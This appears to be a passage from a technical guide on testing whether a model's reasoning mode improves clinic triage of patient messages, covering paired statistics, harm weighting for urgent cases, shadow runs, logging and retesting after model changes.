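To keep the arithmetic simple, take one run of each mode:

| Messages | Urgent | Other | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right in both modes | 40 | 830 | 870 |
| Helped by thinking | 1 | 39 | 40 |
| Hurt by thinking | 6 | 24 | 30 |
| Wrong in both modes | 3 | 57 | 60 |
| **Total** | **50** | **950** | **1,000** |

Thinking off gets 900 messages right and thinking on gets 910, a gain of one percentage point. With *h* helped and *k* hurt messages out of *n*, the gain and its 95% interval are

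$$\frac{h-k}{n} \pm \frac{1.96}{n}\sqrt{h+k-\frac{(h-k)^2}{n}} = 0.010 \pm 0.016$$

or about −0.6 to +2.6 points. Thinking could be slightly worse than answering directly, or better by a useful amount. If the clinics had ignored the pairing and treated the two scores as coming from separate sets of messages, the interval would have run from −1.6 to +3.6. It is narrower here because the 870 messages that both modes got right and the 60 that both got wrong can't favour either.

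McNemar's test also uses only the messages whose result changed. If the mode made no difference overall, each of the 70 would be equally likely to be helped or hurt. A split at least as uneven as 40 to 30 would then occur about 28% of the time (p = 0.28), so the result is weak evidence that thinking improves accuracy. *Improving Repair Agents with Cause-Chain Diagnoses* (2026) points out that the test treats each recorded result as fixed, so it doesn't show how much another run would differ. With three runs, the clinics can average each message's change across the runs and calculate the usual confidence interval for the mean of those 1,000 numbers.

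A p-value of 0.28 doesn't show that the modes are equally good either. The clinics might prefer thinking off because it is cheaper and faster, as long as it isn't much less accurate. To test that, they need to set a non-inferiority margin, the largest loss they would accept, before they see the results. Thinking off scored 1.0 point lower, with an interval from 2.6 points lower to 0.6 higher. If the margin is 3 points, thinking off passes because the whole interval lies within it. If the margin is 2 points, the test hasn't ruled out an unacceptable loss. The clinics would need about 5,500 messages to have an 80% chance of detecting a true one-point gain.

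If the clinics test several effort levels, one may win by chance. With this much noise, the best of five equally good levels would still get about five more messages right than the average. The clinics should confirm the winner on messages they didn't use to choose it.

### The 50 urgent messages

Thinking got 15 more of the non-urgent messages right but 5 fewer of the urgent ones. The clinics decided before the test that an error on an urgent message does 20 times as much harm as any other:

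$$\Delta\text{harm} = 20 \times (6 - 1) + 1 \times (24 - 39) = 100 - 15 = +85$$

Thinking raises total harm by 85 units, from 176 to 261, although it also raises accuracy by one point. People may well dispute the weight of 20, but thinking does more harm than good in this test at any weight above 3.

Basu and colleagues' results show how badly accuracy can mislead when emergencies are rare. Gemini 3.1 Pro missed 162 of the 165 hazards in their test, while Claude Opus 4.7 missed 116. Gemini still had the higher accuracy, 91.4% to 82.4% when calculated from their published counts, because it raised very few false alarms. A program that marked every message harmless would have scored 91.75%.

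The clinics' urgent result is still uncertain, because it rests on seven messages. If thinking made no difference, a split as uneven as six to one would occur in either direction with probability

$$p = 2 \times \frac{\binom{7}{0} + \binom{7}{1}}{2^7} = \frac{16}{128} = 0.125$$

The 95% interval for the change in total harm is about −20 to +190 units, and this is a rough estimate because nearly all the uncertainty comes from the same seven messages. Turning thinking off for now is a reasonable precaution, especially since it costs less. But the clinics shouldn't conclude that thinking is worse at spotting emergencies until they have more urgent cases.

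If thinking worsens the responses to 12% of urgent messages and improves 2%, a test with about 110 urgent messages would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the difference is half as large, the test would need about 400. Basu and colleagues planned to use about 150 hazards to detect a five-point difference between tools. By the standard formula, 150 is enough only if nearly all the disagreements between the tools favour the same one.

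The clinics could collect test messages in a shadow run, in which both modes sort every new message while nurses work as before and don't see the results. In four weeks, 8,000 messages would include about 400 urgent ones. This is better than searching old records for messages that staff treated as urgent, which would leave out those whose urgency nobody recognised at the time.

Clinicians need to label only the messages on which the modes disagree, perhaps 600 of the 8,000, along with a random sample of the rest. When both modes choose the same queue, they are both right or both wrong, so thinking can't have helped or hurt. The random sample reveals errors that both modes make, and mixing it in stops the clinicians from assuming that every message is difficult.

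Suppose that in the shadow run, thinking helps 8 urgent messages and hurts 30, and helps 300 other messages and hurts 180. A split as uneven as 30 to 8 would occur by chance in only about one in 2,000 tests. Thinking increases harm by 20 × 22 − 120 = 320 units, or 40 per 1,000 messages, with an interval of about 9 to 71. This increase is less than half what the first test suggested, but it is now reasonably clear that thinking makes the sorting worse overall.

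### Checks that accuracy leaves out

The clinics also record how each request ended, how confident the model was, how long it took and what it cost. These are invented results from the first 1,000 messages:

| | Thinking off | Thinking on |
|---|---|---|
| No queue because the model reached the output cap | 0 | 6 |
| Queue named in a form the software couldn't read | 2 | 3 |
| Messages with stated confidence below 90% | 180 | 110 |
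| Errors among those messages | 61 of 100 | 38 of 90 |
| Median delay | 1 second | 9 seconds |
| Delay exceeded by the slowest 5% | 2 seconds | 48 seconds |
| Cost | $2 | $14 |

If the six cut-off answers include replies to several of the urgent messages that the model handled worse with reasoning, the clinics should raise the output cap and repeat the test before concluding that the reasoning itself was at fault. Moon keeps such answers separate by sorting every paid request into one of five outcomes: right, wrong, no answer because of the cap, no answer for another reason, or a service failure.

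An answer can also get lost in the model's reasoning. Martin describes a customer-support test in which an old prompt told Claude Opus 5.5 to work in a scratchpad, although the model already had built-in thinking. On three tickets, it wrote its tool call inside the reasoning, so the tool never ran. A test that checked only the reasoning might have counted those tickets as successes.

The confidence figures matter if nurses check only the answers with confidence below 90%. They would catch 61 errors and leave 39 in the queues with thinking off, compared with 38 caught and 52 left with it on. The clinics shouldn't reject thinking for this reason alone, because the nurses also check 70 more messages when it is off. A fair comparison would use a separate threshold for each mode, so that nurses review the same number of messages in both.

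Average delay is a poor guide to the worst waits. On the 20 problems for which Moon reports delay, Claude Fable 5's median was about 18 seconds, but its slowest response took eight minutes. Costs can also vary widely. Five identical high-effort requests to Sonnet 5 ranged in cost from less than a tenth of a cent to 39 cents.

### A rule for each type of message

The clinics might like to use thinking only on messages that aren't urgent, but they can't know which those are until the model has sorted them. They need something they know in advance, such as the form the patient filled in. The shadow run gives these results for the clinics' three forms:

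| Form | Messages | Urgent: helped, hurt | Other: helped, hurt | Change in harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New symptoms | 2,400 | 6, 22 | 55, 62 | +327 |
| Medicines | 2,000 | 2, 7 | 70, 55 | +85 |
| Bookings and paperwork | 3,600 | 0, 1 | 175, 63 | −92 |

The clinics turn thinking off for new symptoms. They also turn it off for medicines, where the result is uncertain but thinking has shown no benefit that would justify its cost and delay. For bookings and paperwork, thinking puts 111 more messages in the right queue. The extra tokens cost $43, or about 39 cents per additional right answer, which is probably less than the cost of a nurse's time to move a message. However, five more urgent errors among those 3,600 messages would cancel the gain.

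This rule is a simple router, and it makes routing errors of its own. For example, a patient might use the booking form to write, "Please cancel Thursday, my chest hurts too much to drive." Having a nurse skim the booking messages within a few hours, whatever queue they are in, is safer than relying on a list of alarming words. In Basu and colleagues' study, hand-written rules of this kind caught only 10 of 165 hazards.

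The rule also needs a fallback for requests that fail. If the model names no valid queue or reaches the output cap, the message goes straight to a nurse, as though it were urgent. If a thinking request takes longer than 30 seconds, the software uses the thinking-off result and marks the message for review. Laddering doesn't help with wrong labels, because the software can't detect when a valid queue is the wrong one.

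Neither mode is good enough to sort messages without a person. With thinking off, the model missed 4 of the 50 urgent messages in the first test, so the nurses still have to read every queue the same day. Basu and colleagues also found no tool or combination of tools accurate enough to work unassisted. One screen in their study caught 86% of hazards, but it flagged 729 of every 1,000 messages, so it would save the staff little reading. Before the clinics rely on review, they should count how many messages their nurses can read in a day.

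### Two examples from Anthropic

Anthropic has automated part of this work with a tool that tries different models, effort levels and prompts on a customer's own test set. In Martin's main example, the tool started with a customer-support agent that used Claude Opus 4.8 at high effort and ended with Sonnet 5 at low effort and a revised prompt. On 14 tickets held out from the search, the original set-up scored 78.6%, and the new one scored 90.5% at about a fifth of the cost.

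Keeping some tickets back was sound practice. The search had access to its own failures on the training tickets and reached 98.9% on those, so the lower score on new tickets is more believable. But 14 tickets are very few. A score of 90.5% isn't possible with one pass-or-fail result per ticket, since 12 passes would be 85.7% and 13 would be 92.9%. The published figures fit 38 and 33 passes out of 42, which suggests that each ticket was run three times. If so, the whole gain is five passes, and two tickets could account for it.

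The example also can't show that low effort is as good as high effort, because the model and the prompt changed too. The prompt seems to have mattered a lot. When the search first moved to Sonnet 5 at low effort, training accuracy fell to 88.9%, and it recovered only after the tool added rules for routing tickets and capping refunds. A company could reasonably try the cheaper set-up based on this result, but it should run a larger paired test before switching.

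Martin's second example is LegalBench, a public set of legal reasoning tasks. Starting with Opus 5.5, another Anthropic tool set effort to low, cached part of the prompt and sent the requests through a cheaper batch service. Thinking tokens fell by about 84% and cost by about 67%, while accuracy changed by less than a point.

This is better evidence about effort, at least for accuracy, because caching and batching change how the service processes and bills a request, not what the model does. The 67% saving comes from all three changes, so a firm that can't use batches because it needs immediate answers would save less. Martin doesn't report how many answers low effort improved or worsened, which a law firm would want to know for its most serious mistakes, such as a missed deadline.

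### Release, logging and retesting

After the shadow run, the clinics release the rule in stages, starting with 5% of messages. That is 100 a week, of which about five are urgent. This small release can quickly reveal slow responses, broken labels or nurses who stop reading the routine queue, but it is much too small to show a rise in missed urgent messages. If the model went from missing 8% of urgent messages to 18%, misses would rise from about 0.4 a week to 0.9. The clinics therefore keep the shadow comparison running on a larger share of messages until the release is complete.

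For each message, the software logs:

- the model version that answered, the prompt version and the form
- the thinking mode and effort level requested, and the reasoning tokens used
- the queue, the stated confidence, the delay and the reason the response ended
- any later change of queue by a nurse

The log needs both the requested setting and the token count, because Moon found that a response with no reasoning tokens could mean either that thinking was off or that an adaptive model had skipped it. A sudden change in the counts is also an early warning. If the model normally uses reasoning on 80% of booking messages and one Monday uses it on only 40%, something has changed, even if nobody at the clinics touched the settings.

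The clinics repeat the paired test whenever the model, default, effort level, prompt or output cap changes. They compare the new set-up with the old one using the same non-inferiority margin, and count urgent errors separately. A good average isn't enough, since Anthropic's own tests showed only a slight loss before it lowered Claude Code's default effort. Even a routine upgrade can cause outright failures. When Martin's team moved old support prompts from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5.5, one retired thinking setting made the service reject every ticket-routing request.

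Official guidance supports this kind of retesting, though mostly in general terms. Joint Commission and CHAI's *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare*, 2025 guidance from a US hospital accreditor and an industry coalition, recommends regular local testing, with more frequent checks for tools that influence clinical decisions. It also advises hospitals to have vendors tell them about model changes that "might require an unplanned performance check", and suggests treating a large drop in a tool's performance after an update as a patient safety event. NHS England's *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products*, which covers software that listens to consultations and drafts notes, calls for contracts that let hospitals monitor performance and manage changes, including AI model updates. The clinics' own contract should state that a new default effort level counts as such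 a change.

US rules for medical devices that use generative AI are still being developed. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) covers AI devices whose makers describe in advance the changes they plan and how they will test them. For generative AI, FDA (2026) has so far published only a discussion paper, with comments due by October 19. It discusses testing before release and monitoring afterwards in proportion to risk. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) list how often to monitor among the open questions in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report from the US standards agency NIST, and describe best practice as still immature.

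Between full tests, the clinics can rerun a smaller set made up entirely of urgent messages. Suppose that it contains 300 and the new set-up misses none. The true miss rate *q* could still be above zero. The highest rate that would produce a clean result at least 5% of the time satisfies

$$(1-q)^{300} = 0.05, \quad\text{so}\quad q \approx \frac{3}{300} = 1\%$$

With 100 urgent messages a week, a 1% miss rate means about one missed emergency a week. A smaller test set gives even weaker evidence. Claude Fable 5 solved all 30 of Moon's problems, but by a slightly stricter calculation its true failure rate could be as high as 11.6%. Running the same 30 problems ten times would give 300 results but wouldn't lower that limit to 1%, because patients will send messages that aren't in the set.
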